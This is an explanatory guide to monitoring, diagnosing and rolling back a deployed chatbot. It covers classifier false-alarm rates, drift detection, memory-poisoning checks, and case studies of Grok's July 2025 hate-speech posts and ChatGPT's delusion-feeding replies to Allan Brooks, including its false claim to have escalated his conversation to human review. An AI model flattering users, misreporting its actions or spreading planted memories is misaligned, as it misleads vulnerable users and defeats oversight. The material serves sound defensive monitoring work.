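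People who belong to several groups can still carry effects from one to another. *Graph Cluster Randomization* (Ugander, Karrer and colleagues, 2013) proposes assigning whole clusters of connected people together. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) describes a two-week test at Facebook that compared this with ordinary assignment. Facebook changed the buttons that viewers used to reply to Stories (short-lived posts) and measured the effect on the people who had posted them. With ordinary assignment, the effect on posters was not statistically significant, partly because each poster had viewers in both arms of the test. Cluster assignment gave significantly larger estimates. Because each cluster counts as roughly one observation, a clustered test needs many more conversations.

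### Checking the results early

The developer will want to check the results every day, but ordinary statistical tests are designed for a single check at the end. If the releases are equally safe and the developer runs a 5% test daily for 16 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is more than 20%. *Analysis of Large Scale Web Experiments Using Sequences of Estimators* (2017) warns of this problem. Testing four entry points separately raises the chance further, since even one check of each gives about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm.

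*Always Valid Inference* (Johari and Pekelis, 2015) describes tests that keep the false-alarm rate at 5% no matter when the developer stops them. Uber uses a test of this kind to check its releases continuously. These tests require stronger evidence at each check, so small effects take longer to confirm.

For a chatbot, declaring an update safe too early is worse than raising a false alarm. A false alarm only delays a good update, so the developer can pause on fairly weak evidence of harm. Three days without an alarm would be weak evidence of safety, because each arm of the test would contain only 15,000 public replies. A 50% rise in harmful conversations would mean about 22 instead of 15, a difference that could easily be mistaken for chance.

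### Keeping test conversations out of the next training set

Testing a learning chatbot can also change the releases being compared. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes this problem, which it calls symbiosis bias, in systems that choose content for users. If the two algorithms being compared train on a shared pool of data, each learns from the other's users, and the measured difference between them becomes unreliable.

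The imaginary chatbot's weights stay fixed during a 16-day test, but its shared memory may change. If the new release saves a bad lesson and the old release reads it, harm rises in both test groups and the comparison may show no difference. Each group therefore needs its own copy of the shared memory.

The same problem also arises, more slowly, through the next training set. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) points out that data pooled from the old and new versions differ from what either version would have produced alone. It proposes training a second model to estimate how likely each example was to come from each arm of the test, then weighting the examples accordingly.

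A simpler precaution is to label every conversation with its release number and keep the new release's conversations out of training until that release has passed. The 10% stage would hold back about 1.6 million conversations over 16 days, or roughly 5% of the 30 million collected between retrainings. If the update fails, the developer can discard those conversations without losing much data.

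## Monitoring live conversations for harm

Once an update has reached nearly everyone, only a small control group remains for comparison. Users also keep asking new things, and a news event or hostile campaign can expose a fault months after the release passed its tests. The developer needs to notice harm quickly, identify which entry point it comes from, and report it to someone who can act.

### What each layer catches

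No single method is enough, so a developer should combine several.

| Layer | What it catches | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Safety classifier on each message | A threat or sexual content in one reply | Harm that builds up over many turns |
| Classifier on the whole conversation | Growing flattery, delusion or dependence | Trouble in short chats |
| Human review of a random sample | New kinds of harm that no classifier knows | Anything rare |
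| User reports | Harm that the user recognises | Harm that the user believes or enjoys |
| Public complaints | Offensive public replies | Most private chats |
| Fixed probe questions, sent to every entry point each hour | Changes in the chatbot itself | Changes in what users ask |
| Checks on learned state | False memories spreading across accounts | Harm that leaves no memory |

Of these, only the message classifier can stop a reply before it goes out. The conversation classifier should run every few turns, because some chats last for weeks and have no obvious end.

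Fixed probes help distinguish a change in the chatbot from a change in its users. If the same questions start getting worse answers, the cause is probably the model, the connector or a search result. Sending fifty questions an hour to each of the imaginary chatbot's four entry points comes to 4,800 questions a day, less than 0.5% of its traffic.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose the imaginary chatbot's safety classifier catches 95% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others. On a normal day, 1,000 of the million conversations are harmful.

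- Correct flags: 0.95 × 1,000 = 950
- False alarms: 0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990
- Total: 10,940, of which 950 (8.7%) are right

The classifier is fairly accurate, but harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares this to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

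If one reviewer can read 200 conversations a day, the developer needs 55 reviewers to read every flagged conversation. A second model could check the flags first. If it dismissed 90% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the correct flags, about 1,900 flags would remain, 47% of them correct, and ten reviewers could read them. But this works only if the two models make different mistakes. If both learned from the same examples, both may flag the same dark but harmless role-play.

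The classifier also misses 50 harmful conversations a day, among the 989,060 that it did not flag. A reviewer reading 500 randomly chosen unflagged conversations a day would find one about every 40 days. Reviewers will find more if they mostly read conversations that the classifier scored just below its threshold, plus a smaller random sample to catch harms that it doesn't detect at all.

### How often users show signs of crisis

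Published figures on users in crisis are also low as percentages. OpenAI released these estimates for ChatGPT in October 2025:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The figure for messages about suicide is broader than the figure for users because it also covers implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. OpenAI warned that its estimates could change considerably as its methods improved. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) still used them in August 2026, calculating that 0.15% of 900 million weekly users would be 1.35 million people.

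According to The Decoder, Anthropic found severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in about 1 of every 1,300 conversations with Claude, and severe potential to distort the user's actions in 1 of every 6,000. At the first rate, the imaginary chatbot would have about 770 such conversations a day.

OpenAI counted users who seemed to be in trouble, whereas Anthropic counted conversations in which the chatbot might have harmed someone. A monitoring system should record both, because a user in crisis may receive a good reply or a bad one. In *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, Nix (2026) reported for Time on research that found chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to help.

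### A separate alarm for each entry point

If harmful conversations among public replies rise tenfold, from 50 a day to 500, and nothing else changes, the rate of harmful conversations across the whole chatbot rises only from 0.1% to 0.145%. The developer cannot see even this small increase directly, because they can count only the conversations the classifier flags, and most of those flags are false.

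| | Normal day | After the rise | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations, public replies | 50 | 500 | +900% |
| Flags, public replies | 547 | 970 | +77% |
| Harmful conversations, whole chatbot | 1,000 | 1,450 | +45% |
| Flags, whole chatbot | 10,940 | 11,363 | +4% |

Each entry point needs its own alarm, because a 77% rise in flags among public replies is much easier to notice than a 4% rise in the total, which a busy Saturday could cause.

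Public replies normally produce about 23 flags an hour. If the alarm is set to go off at 38, chance alone will trigger it about once every 19 days. After the tenfold rise, public replies would produce about 40 flags an hour, and the alarm would go off within two hours about 89% of the time. These figures assume steady traffic throughout the day. A real alarm should compare each hour with the same hour in earlier weeks.

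An hourly limit is poor at catching slow or modest rises. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring as change-point detection, a branch of statistics that dates from the 1950s and tries to detect a lasting shift quickly without too many false alarms. One of its standard tools is the cumulative sum, which adds up small excesses from day to day:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + zₜ − 0.5)

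Here zₜ is how far day t's flags are above normal, measured in standard deviations. Subtracting 0.5 makes the sum drift back to zero on ordinary days, and the alarm goes off when C passes 5. For public replies, one standard deviation is about 23 flags a day. A lasting rise from 50 to 75 harmful conversations a day adds roughly that many flags, and the cumulative sum would detect it after about ten days on average. An alarm that goes off only when a single day is three standard deviations above normal would take about 44 days on average. With steady traffic, either alarm would go off falsely about once every two years or less often, but real traffic varies more.

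Even a correct alarm shows only that the number of flags has changed. New slang could double the number of wrongly flagged conversations without any increase in harm. The developer needs ground truth, meaning a reliable judgement of which conversations were harmful, but this may come late or never. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes tests designed to detect only shifts that make performance worse. The developer would still need people to judge a sample of flagged conversations from before and after the alarm.

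### Watching what the chatbot remembers

A poisoned memory may do no visible harm for days, so the developer should also monitor what the chatbot has learned directly. Software can group new memories by meaning and count how many accounts have saved something similar in the past hour. If a new claim normally comes from at most five accounts an hour, and 300 accounts save a note within an hour that the city's night buses are now free, the software should alert the people who approve entries for the shared memory.

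The claim may be true, because real news also makes many people say the same thing at once. A campaign is more likely if most of the accounts are a few days old and all wrote through public replies.

The developer should also check memories that contain instructions to the chatbot, such as "always recommend this company", and any shared memory that the chatbot suddenly starts using in thousands of conversations. The developer can also keep a few test accounts that nobody uses, since a new memory in one of them would mean that information is leaking between accounts. An attacker who varies the wording and works slowly could still escape notice. There is little public evidence on how well any of these checks would work for a social chatbot.

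### Detecting a silent change

A chatbot's behaviour can change even when its developer hasn't released an update. The developer may rent the model from a company that updates it under the same name, or some servers may be faulty, as in Anthropic's 2025 routing fault. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 under the same API name two months apart and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed (cited in Kaplan, 2026, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*).

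One very cheap test uses token probabilities. A token is the fragment of text that a model predicts at each step, and some APIs return the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent models the single letter "x" and asked for one token back. Because the probabilities fluctuate slightly between identical requests, the test compares averages from two batches of requests:

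S = average over tokens of |mean log probability in batch 1 − mean log probability in batch 2|

To test whether S is unusually large, a program shuffles the requests between the batches many times and counts how often S after a shuffle is at least as large as the original S. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

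The team then monitored 189 endpoints (addresses where a provider offers a particular model) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. When the team asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details. The method's main limitation is that only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

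*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that detects changes to a model using only the text of its replies. The test looks for inputs where two tokens are almost tied as the most likely first token. With the randomness setting at zero, a model usually gives the same first token every time, but at a near-tie it varies between the two. Even a tiny change in the weights tends to break the tie, and then only one of the two appears.

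An unchanged model would still give the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time (2 × ½³). The test therefore uses five such inputs, which lowers the chance of a repeat on all five to about one in 1,000. Over 23 days, the team found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. The provider's public log confirmed that one of these changes occurred when the provider redirected requests for one Mistral model to another.

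These tests don't show whether a change made the chatbot worse, and using them to compare services requires care. Miao (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, compared text from pairs of endpoints using five probes and 250 requests. The test usually detected a substituted model, but different settings could also trigger it when the model was the same. The imaginary chatbot's developer should therefore use two sets of probes. The first runs without the services' prompts and checks whether every group of servers has the same model. The second goes through the full connectors, and the developer compares each entry point's answers mainly with earlier answers from the same entry point.

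For behaviour, *RADE* (2026) suggests measuring how often two versions choose a different type of outcome, such as answering, refusing or passing the case to a person:

D = P(outcome of version 1 ≠ outcome of version 2)

The same formula can compare two entry points. If the app and the messenger differ on 20 of 400 probes, D is 5%. D counts both true and false answers as answering, so it does not change when a true answer becomes a false one. The developer therefore also needs to score the content of the answers.

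A difference of 5% may also be noise. Kaplan notes that in an earlier study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the same version gave inconsistent results 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. A null test, which compares the chatbot with itself, shows how much variation to expect.

Kaplan also trained two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The harmful advice made them more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests, but a single score averaged over all the questions would have missed the change. When one model was allowed to reason before answering, its answers looked normal even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful, although they got steadily worse as the harmful share grew if reasoning was turned off.

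A developer might turn reasoning off for public replies to save time but leave it on in the app. A fault in the weights could then appear only in public replies, so the probes should test both settings.

### What NIST found about monitoring

Most of this work has no agreed standards. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects the difficulties. It was written for NIST, the US government's standards institute, which published it in March as NIST AI 800-4. The paper draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. It sorts the material into six categories of monitoring, and the examples in the table apply these categories to the imaginary chatbot.

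| Category | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Are the night bus times correct? |
| Operational | Whether service is consistent across the infrastructure | Does one group of servers give worse replies? |
| Human factors | Whether the system is transparent to people and of high quality | Do users know what the chatbot remembers? |
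| Security | Whether the system can resist attacks and misuse | Is someone planting false memories? |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | Do public replies carry an AI label where the law requires one? |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether the system promotes human flourishing | Are regular users becoming lonelier? |

NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the document, lists fragmented logs and the difficulty of detecting drift among the main barriers to monitoring. Fragmented logs are a particular problem for a chatbot on several services. For example, a user may post a screenshot on X of a message the chatbot sent in a messaging app, but the app's logs are in a separate system and the user has a different account name there. The developer can reduce this problem by recording every conversation in one format, with its entry point, release number, connector version and classifier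 scores.

The summary also points to a lack of research on how people and AI systems influence each other over time, which matters for a chatbot that learns from its users. Workshop participants complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage and that it is often unclear what to do after detecting an anomaly. The summary records these views but does not test any monitoring methods.

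### A million words without an effective response

In May 2025, ChatGPT drew a user named Allan Brooks into delusions that lasted nearly a month. It told him that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world was in his hands. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later analysed the million-word transcript with Brooks's permission. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), he reports that he ran OpenAI's own safety tools on the transcript and they repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages.

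The tools were classifiers that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had released that March. In a sample of 200 messages, they flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages for "unwavering agreement", according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*. More than 90% affirmed that the user was unique, Futurism reported. OpenAI had not committed to using the classifiers on live conversations, and there was no public sign that it did. The company therefore had a way to detect the problem but apparently no process for helping Brooks if his conversation was flagged.

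One transcript does not show how often the classifiers would flag harmless chats, in which people often ask a chatbot for encouragement and it often agrees with them. A developer would first have to measure the rate of false alarms, and should probably act on long runs of flags instead of single flagged messages.

Brooks's attempts to report the problem failed too. ChatGPT told him that it had escalated the conversation for human review, but OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not do this. When Brooks wrote to the support team, he received instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him. When he asked for his case to go to the safety or legal team, he got a general message about the chatbot's mistakes.

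The developer should decide in advance who responds to each alarm, how quickly, and what they may do. For example, if the classifier flagged 20 of the last 30 replies in a conversation, the software could switch to a more cautious model, stop saving memories and alert a trained reviewer. The developer should also decide how reports from users and outsiders will reach people with the authority to act. Anthropic has internal procedures for safety concerns reported by users and outsiders.

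OpenAI has since made some of these changes. In October 2025 it said it was sending some sensitive conversations to safer models and suggesting breaks during long sessions. It estimated that unsatisfactory replies in several mental-health areas had fallen by 65–80%. This is encouraging, but OpenAI used its own definitions and measurements. Santa Clara University quotes an earlier warning from Adler that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that make them look good.

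### Privacy and the need to look

Most monitoring requires software or people to read users' messages, which sometimes contain things they have told nobody else. NPR describes the case of Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT for months. Her parents, her best friend and her therapist did not know how ill she was. In such a case, the chatbot's developer may be the only one with a chance to notice the danger.

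False alarms, however, expose people who have done nothing wrong. If reviewers read every flagged conversation from the imaginary chatbot, they would read about 300,000 harmless ones a month. Outsiders may also seek access to stored conversations. According to Anthropic, government requests for data can include what users wrote. People who expect strangers to read their chats may stop confiding in the chatbot or move to one with weaker safeguards.

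End-to-end encryption does not settle the conflict between monitoring and privacy, because the developer still receives every private chat with the chatbot. In a group, however, the classifier may receive only the messages that address the chatbot, which may not be enough to identify a joke as part of a bullying campaign. The developer also cannot see where users forward the chatbot's replies. In encrypted groups, it has to rely more on users to report harm and choose to include the surrounding messages.

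A reasonable compromise is to have software check every conversation and people read only the relevant part of those that two classifiers have flagged. Reviewers should not see names unless someone is in danger, and the system should record every time an employee opens a conversation. The random sample could come only from users who have agreed to it, but these users may differ from those who refuse.

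Developers can also study trends without having anyone read individual conversations. Anthropic described a tool for this, Clio, in a 2024 paper, and refers readers to that paper for an explanation of its current tool, Anthropic Insights. In the process described in Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers fixed questions about each, such as whether the assistant ever disagreed with the user. The software then groups similar answers, Claude describes each group, and the software discards any group with too few conversations or accounts.

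In 2026 Anthropic used the tool to give researchers at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation group METR summaries of about 250,000 conversations each. Specialists at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results. They could not identify anyone, but they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially.

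Larger minimums protect users better but hide rare harms. A sample of 250,000 of the imaginary chatbot's conversations would contain only about 12 harmful public replies, and a privacy minimum might remove them all. The summaries can also exaggerate problems. Anthropic warns that if a question requires Claude to name a fault in every conversation, Claude will report one even where the assistant behaved well, so the question needs a "nothing notable" option. Summaries also cannot direct help to a particular person in danger, so a classifier or reviewer still has to examine that person's conversation.

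## Finding the cause and choosing what to withdraw

An alarm shows that something may be wrong, but not what caused it or how much of the chatbot to switch off. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early framework for restricting AI models after release, separates containment, which limits the damage, from remediation, which removes the cause. If the harm is severe, the developer should contain it before finishing the diagnosis.

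### The order of diagnosis

1. Confirm the harm with saved examples. Each example should include everything the model received, along with the release number, the connector version, the memories used and the server that replied. The developer should replay each example many times. If a fault appears in 30% of attempts, three replays will miss it 34% of the time, but ten will miss it only 3% of the time.
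2. List which services and releases show the fault. The developer can send the saved examples through every connector and to the control group's old release. If the old release fails just as often, the new one is probably not the cause.
3. Compare the time the fault began with every recent change. The list should include prompts, classifier settings, routing and search tools, as well as changes by the services' owners. Complaints may start days after the fault, so the developer should search the logs for earlier cases.
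4. Remove the suspected changes one at a time and retest. Engineers call this ablation.

Ablation can mislead when changes interact. If two lines of a prompt can each cause the fault, removing only one leaves the fault in place, and the developer may wrongly rule that line out. If the fault needs both lines, removing either one fixes it. The developer should therefore also add each line on its own to a working version. For ten suspect lines, removing each and adding each takes 20 tests, whereas testing every combination would take 1,024.

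### What each pattern suggests

| Where the fault appears | Likely cause | Quick check |
|---|---|---|
| One entry point | Its connector or system prompt | Send the same text through another connector |
| Every entry point | The weights, or another shared part such as the shared memory | Restore the old weights in a test copy and change nothing else |
| The same users, wherever they write | Their learned state | Replay with an empty memory |
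| Some users or requests, with no common memory | Routing or a faulty group of servers | Replay on another group of servers |
| Mainly hostile threads | The live context, or an instruction to follow it | Replay without the earlier posts |

These patterns suggest a cause but don't prove it. A fault in the weights can show up at only one entry point if the entry points use different reasoning settings, and two faults at once can produce a pattern that fits neither.

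Faults in learned state and routing are easy to confuse because both can affect only some users. Suppose the imaginary chatbot keeps falsely telling one user that the night buses are free. The developer can copy the user's memory to a test account on different servers, then run an empty account on the user's usual servers. If only the account with the copied memory repeats the claim, the memory is the likely cause. If only the empty account repeats it, the developer should check the usual servers.

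### Grok in July 2025

At about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7, 2025, xAI updated code that prepares input for the @grok account on X. By the next day the account was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". According to Jewish Insider, it also gave detailed suggestions for breaking into a user's house and assaulting him. xAI switched off the account's replies shortly after 3 PM on July 8, about 16 hours after the update.

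The company's explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, was that the update had brought back old instructions that xAI no longer meant to use. By removing lines and retesting, xAI identified three that mattered:

- The model should tell it like it is and not fear offending people who are "politically correct".
- It should understand a post's tone, context and language, and reflect them in its reply.
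- It should reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

xAI said these lines together led the model to put engagement ahead of its values and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread. Lily Lim, the company's head of legal affairs, later told lawmakers that nobody had altered the model's parameters or training data, and placed the fault in the bot's "integration layer on X", which corresponds to the connector.

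xAI deleted the old instructions and tested the account on simulations of the threads that had gone wrong. It had disabled only the @grok account on X and said that no other service using the model was affected, so private chats apparently stayed open. That was a sensible limit if the fault was in the connector. But xAI said it had noticed the bad replies that morning, which means it left the account running for at least three more hours.

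Outside reporting focused on a different change. Over the weekend before the incident, xAI had updated Grok's public system prompt with an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. xAI removed the instruction on Tuesday, July 8, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). The company's public explanation did not mention it.

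The timing fits xAI's account better, because the worst posts came within hours of the code update, while the weekend instruction had been live for a day or more. xAI also seems not to have blamed that instruction, since The Decoder found a similar permission in the prompt for Grok 4, which was announced the next day. However, the weekend instruction may have made the restored instructions more harmful. In New York Times tests reported by The Decoder, Grok answered differently on political violence after the weekend change.

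Outsiders could not check much of this at the time. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that the "tell it like it is" line was missing from xAI's published prompt history. Its absence is consistent with old text hidden in code, but it also means that the published prompts did not show everything the model received. xAI could have largely settled the question by publishing results for the same threads with neither change, each change alone, and both.

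Even if the connector triggered the fault, the model's weights produced the words. Members of Congress asked why an observer should not conclude that the posts reflected patterns in the training data and weights. Engadget noted that some of the Nazi references appeared unprompted, and these are hard to explain as imitation of a thread. Deleting the instructions could stop the posts without changing how the model would respond to similar instructions in future.

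xAI had already had trouble controlling changes to Grok's prompt. In February 2025 an employee added an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation, without asking anyone for confirmation, according to Fortune (2025). On May 14, someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt on X, and Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said the change had bypassed its review process and promised extra checks, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). After the July incident, lawmakers asked what those checks were, in a *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) that Senator Hickenlooper's office posted.

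Reviewing edits to the prompt might have stopped the changes in February and May, but it could easily have missed the one in July, because a code update brought the instructions back. A developer can guard against both kinds of change by having software compare the standing instructions that reach the model with the approved text and raise an alarm if they differ.

### Anthropic's three overlapping faults

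Grok's fault affected only one account and was obvious to anyone reading X. Anthropic had a harder case in August and September 2025, when three separate faults made Claude's replies worse for some users.

| Fault | Began | Where it appeared | When Anthropic finished repairing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | August 5 | Anthropic's own service and, much less often, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI | September 16 on its own service and Vertex AI; September 18 on Bedrock |
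| A faulty setting put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies and errors into code | August 25 | Anthropic's own service | September 2 |
| New code for choosing tokens exposed a bug that could drop the likeliest one | August 25 or 26 | Anthropic's own service | September 4 for Haiku 3.5; September 12 for Opus 3 |

The routing fault first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work among its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% two days later. Bedrock and Vertex AI were barely affected, so their users would have described the same model very differently from users of Anthropic's own service.

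Routing was also "sticky", so after one message went to the wrong server, later messages in the conversation tended to go there too. If 16% of requests had been misrouted independently, someone sending ten messages would have had an 83% chance of at least one bad reply, and most people would have noticed an occasional lapse. Instead, a smaller group got bad replies repeatedly while everyone else saw nothing wrong. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the fault had at least one message misrouted.

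An earlier workaround had hidden the token fault. Engineers added it in December 2024 for a similar problem and removed it in August because they believed they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper bug, which came and went depending on what the machine had just done and even on whether debugging tools were running, so the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. Anthropic never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, but reverted the code there too as a precaution.

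Anthropic's usual tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake and can still complete the task. The tests were also too noisy to detect small changes. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on August 29, the team did not immediately connect them with that day's server change, which had seemed routine. A complete list of changes would have shown the server change next to the jump in complaints.

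Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, continuous testing on live systems and better tools for investigating complaints. It released the routing fix on September 4, but the fix took another 12 days to reach all of Anthropic's own service and 14 to reach all of Bedrock, so some users were still affected after the release. A fix for any chatbot that runs on several services may likewise reach them at different times.

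### Whether the lessons held in 2026

The lessons held only in part. In spring 2026, users complained for weeks that Claude Code had become worse. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company again describes three overlapping changes, this time in the software around the model:

- On March 4 it reduced how long the model reasoned by default, because the tool sometimes seemed frozen. It reversed this on April 7.
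- On March 26 it released a change meant to discard old reasoning once, after a user had been away for an hour. A bug discarded it at every later turn, which made the tool forgetful until April 10.
- On April 16 it added the short-lived instruction to be less wordy.

Anthropic could immediately rule out the API and the systems that run the model, which suggests progress since 2025. But its tests and its staff's own use again failed to reproduce the problems at first. Two unrelated experiments, one of them running only inside the company, interfered with reproducing the memory bug. The wordiness instruction had passed weeks of testing, and engineers found the damage it did only when they removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

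Anthropic has since promised to test every change to Claude Code's prompt broadly and to have more staff use the exact public version. The company was also slow to communicate. It had initially implied that users were largely to blame, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*.

### From blocking a topic to shutting down

O'Brien and colleagues list five kinds of restriction: on particular users, on how often people can use a model, on its features, on what it may be used for, and complete shutdown. They wrote for catastrophic risks, such as help with designing a pathogen, but the same range suits a social chatbot. Its developer has six main choices:

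- Block a topic. This costs little, but users may get around it by rephrasing.
- Switch off a feature, such as image editing or the shared memory.
- Close an entry point. This stops harm there, but users may move elsewhere, as they could after Grok's image limit of January 2026.
- Limit some users, for example by ignoring new accounts during a hostile campaign.
- Revert the release. This undoes a bad update but also removes its improvements.
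- Shut down the whole chatbot. This is the safest choice if the harm is grave and the cause unknown, but it takes help away from everyone.

In the earlier example, harmful public replies rose tenfold, to 500 a day. Suppose one subject accounts for 405 of those 500 and comes up in 1,000 public replies a day. For the table, we assume that the block recognises the subject perfectly and nobody moves to another entry point.

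| Action | Harmful conversations prevented a day | Harmless conversations lost a day | Harmless ones lost per harmful one prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the subject in public replies | 405 | 595 | 1.5 |
| Close public replies | 500 | 49,500 | 99 |
| Shut down the chatbot | 1,450 | 998,550 | 689 |

Blocking a single subject disrupts the service far less than the other options, but it works only if the developer has identified the right subject. The developer can close public replies knowing only where the harm is occurring.

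The severity of the harm can matter far more than doubt about the alarm. If there is a 50% chance that the alarm is false and harm is still at its normal level, closing public replies blocks about 181 harmless conversations for each harmful one it prevents, instead of 99. The table doesn't account for severity, so a rude joke and instructions for suicide each count as one harmful conversation.

Reverting could prevent the 450 extra harmful conversations without losing any harmless ones, but only if the new release caused the increase. O'Brien and colleagues note that a developer may have to withdraw earlier versions too when it is unclear whether they share the fault. For example, if the cause was old posts in the shared memory, an older release could read those posts too.

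### Who can act alone

O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for mild restrictions and a high one for severe ones. They describe the Andon cord, a Toyota system that lets any production-line worker trigger a pause. Amazon gives its customer support agents a similar power to withdraw a product after reports of defects. In one of the paper's invented cases, a model starts misbehaving at night while the chief executive and the head of security are asleep, and the leader of the security team shuts it down without waiting for them.

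The paper leaves the division of authority to each developer. For the imaginary chatbot, it could look like this, with a named person in each role on every shift:

| Fault | Severity | Reach | Can the developer undo the harm? | Evidence needed | First action | Who can act alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude jokes about one subject in group chats | Low | Group members | Mostly | A confirmed pattern | Block the subject | On-call engineer |
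| A false claim in the shared memory | Medium | Every entry point | Mostly, if the records are complete | Two confirmed replies | Switch off the shared memory | On-call engineer |
| Hate speech in public replies | High | Anyone reading the threads | Only partly, because people take screenshots | Three confirmed posts | Close public replies | On-call engineer or duty moderator |
| Instructions for suicide in private chats | Grave | A few people in danger | No | One confirmed reply | Send such conversations to a more cautious model | Duty safety reviewer |
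| Serious harm at several entry points after an update | High | Most users | Only partly | Confirmed cases at two entry points | Revert the release | Release manager |
| Grave harm everywhere, cause unknown | Grave | Everyone | No | Strong suspicion | Shut down | Safety lead |

The developer is justified in acting on weaker evidence when the harm cannot be undone. Under this table, a moderator who confirmed three posts praising Hitler could have closed public replies that morning. If the moderator was wrong and the closure lasted an hour, the imaginary chatbot would lose about 2,100 public conversations. It would lose about 42,000 conversations if everything were shut down for an hour, so fewer people should be able to order a full shutdown.

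Authority to stop the chatbot is useless if the person on duty lacks the password or fears punishment for a false alarm. The developer should give everyone with this authority a working switch, have them practise using it, and promise not to punish reasonable mistakes. Restarting should be harder than stopping. It should require two people, and the chatbot should first pass the saved examples at every entry point the fault could have reached.

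## Rolling back on several services at once

A developer who reverts a release has to do it at every entry point while people are still using the chatbot. How long this takes depends mostly on what the developer prepared before the fault appeared.

### What to prepare

The developer needs a release record, which lists the release running at each entry point and the last good one before it. Suppose the imaginary chatbot's release 42 failed its tests in group chats and went live everywhere else:

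| Entry point | Live release | Live since | Last good release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app | 42 | May 4 | 41 |
| Private messenger | 42 | May 5 | 41 |
| Group chats | 41 | April 2 | 40 |
| Public replies | 42 | May 6 | 41 |

An order to "go back one release" would move group chats to release 40 for no reason, so the order should name release 41.

Product names are too vague for this record because one name can cover different versions. On August 6, 2026, OpenAI put new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna into ChatGPT but kept the July versions, under the same names, in ChatGPT Work and its coding tool Codex (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6 — August Updates*, 2026). The record should also include settings. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI unintentionally reduced how long GPT-5.2 reasoned at one setting, and did not restore the old level until February 4 (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*).

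The last good release also has to be ready to answer users. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes keeping the old and new versions on two identical sets of servers, so that engineers can roll back by redirecting traffic. This is almost instant, but it doubles the cost of the servers while both sets exist, and stored data remains difficult to manage. The alternative is to change the software on the existing servers. AWS's *OPS06-BP03 Employ safe deployment strategies* warns that if the change fails, engineers have to modify the same servers again, which lengthens the recovery.

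The 1% control group from the staged release is a partial substitute that takes little extra work. Those users still have release 41, so the developer knows that it works with the current services. The developer still needs enough servers to run it for everyone.

A developer cannot keep old releases running forever, because each one ties up expensive hardware. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026), OpenAI generally retires models two generations old to free computing power and plans to remove GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT on December 23. The imaginary chatbot's developer could keep one previous release running and store older ones as files, which would take longer to start.

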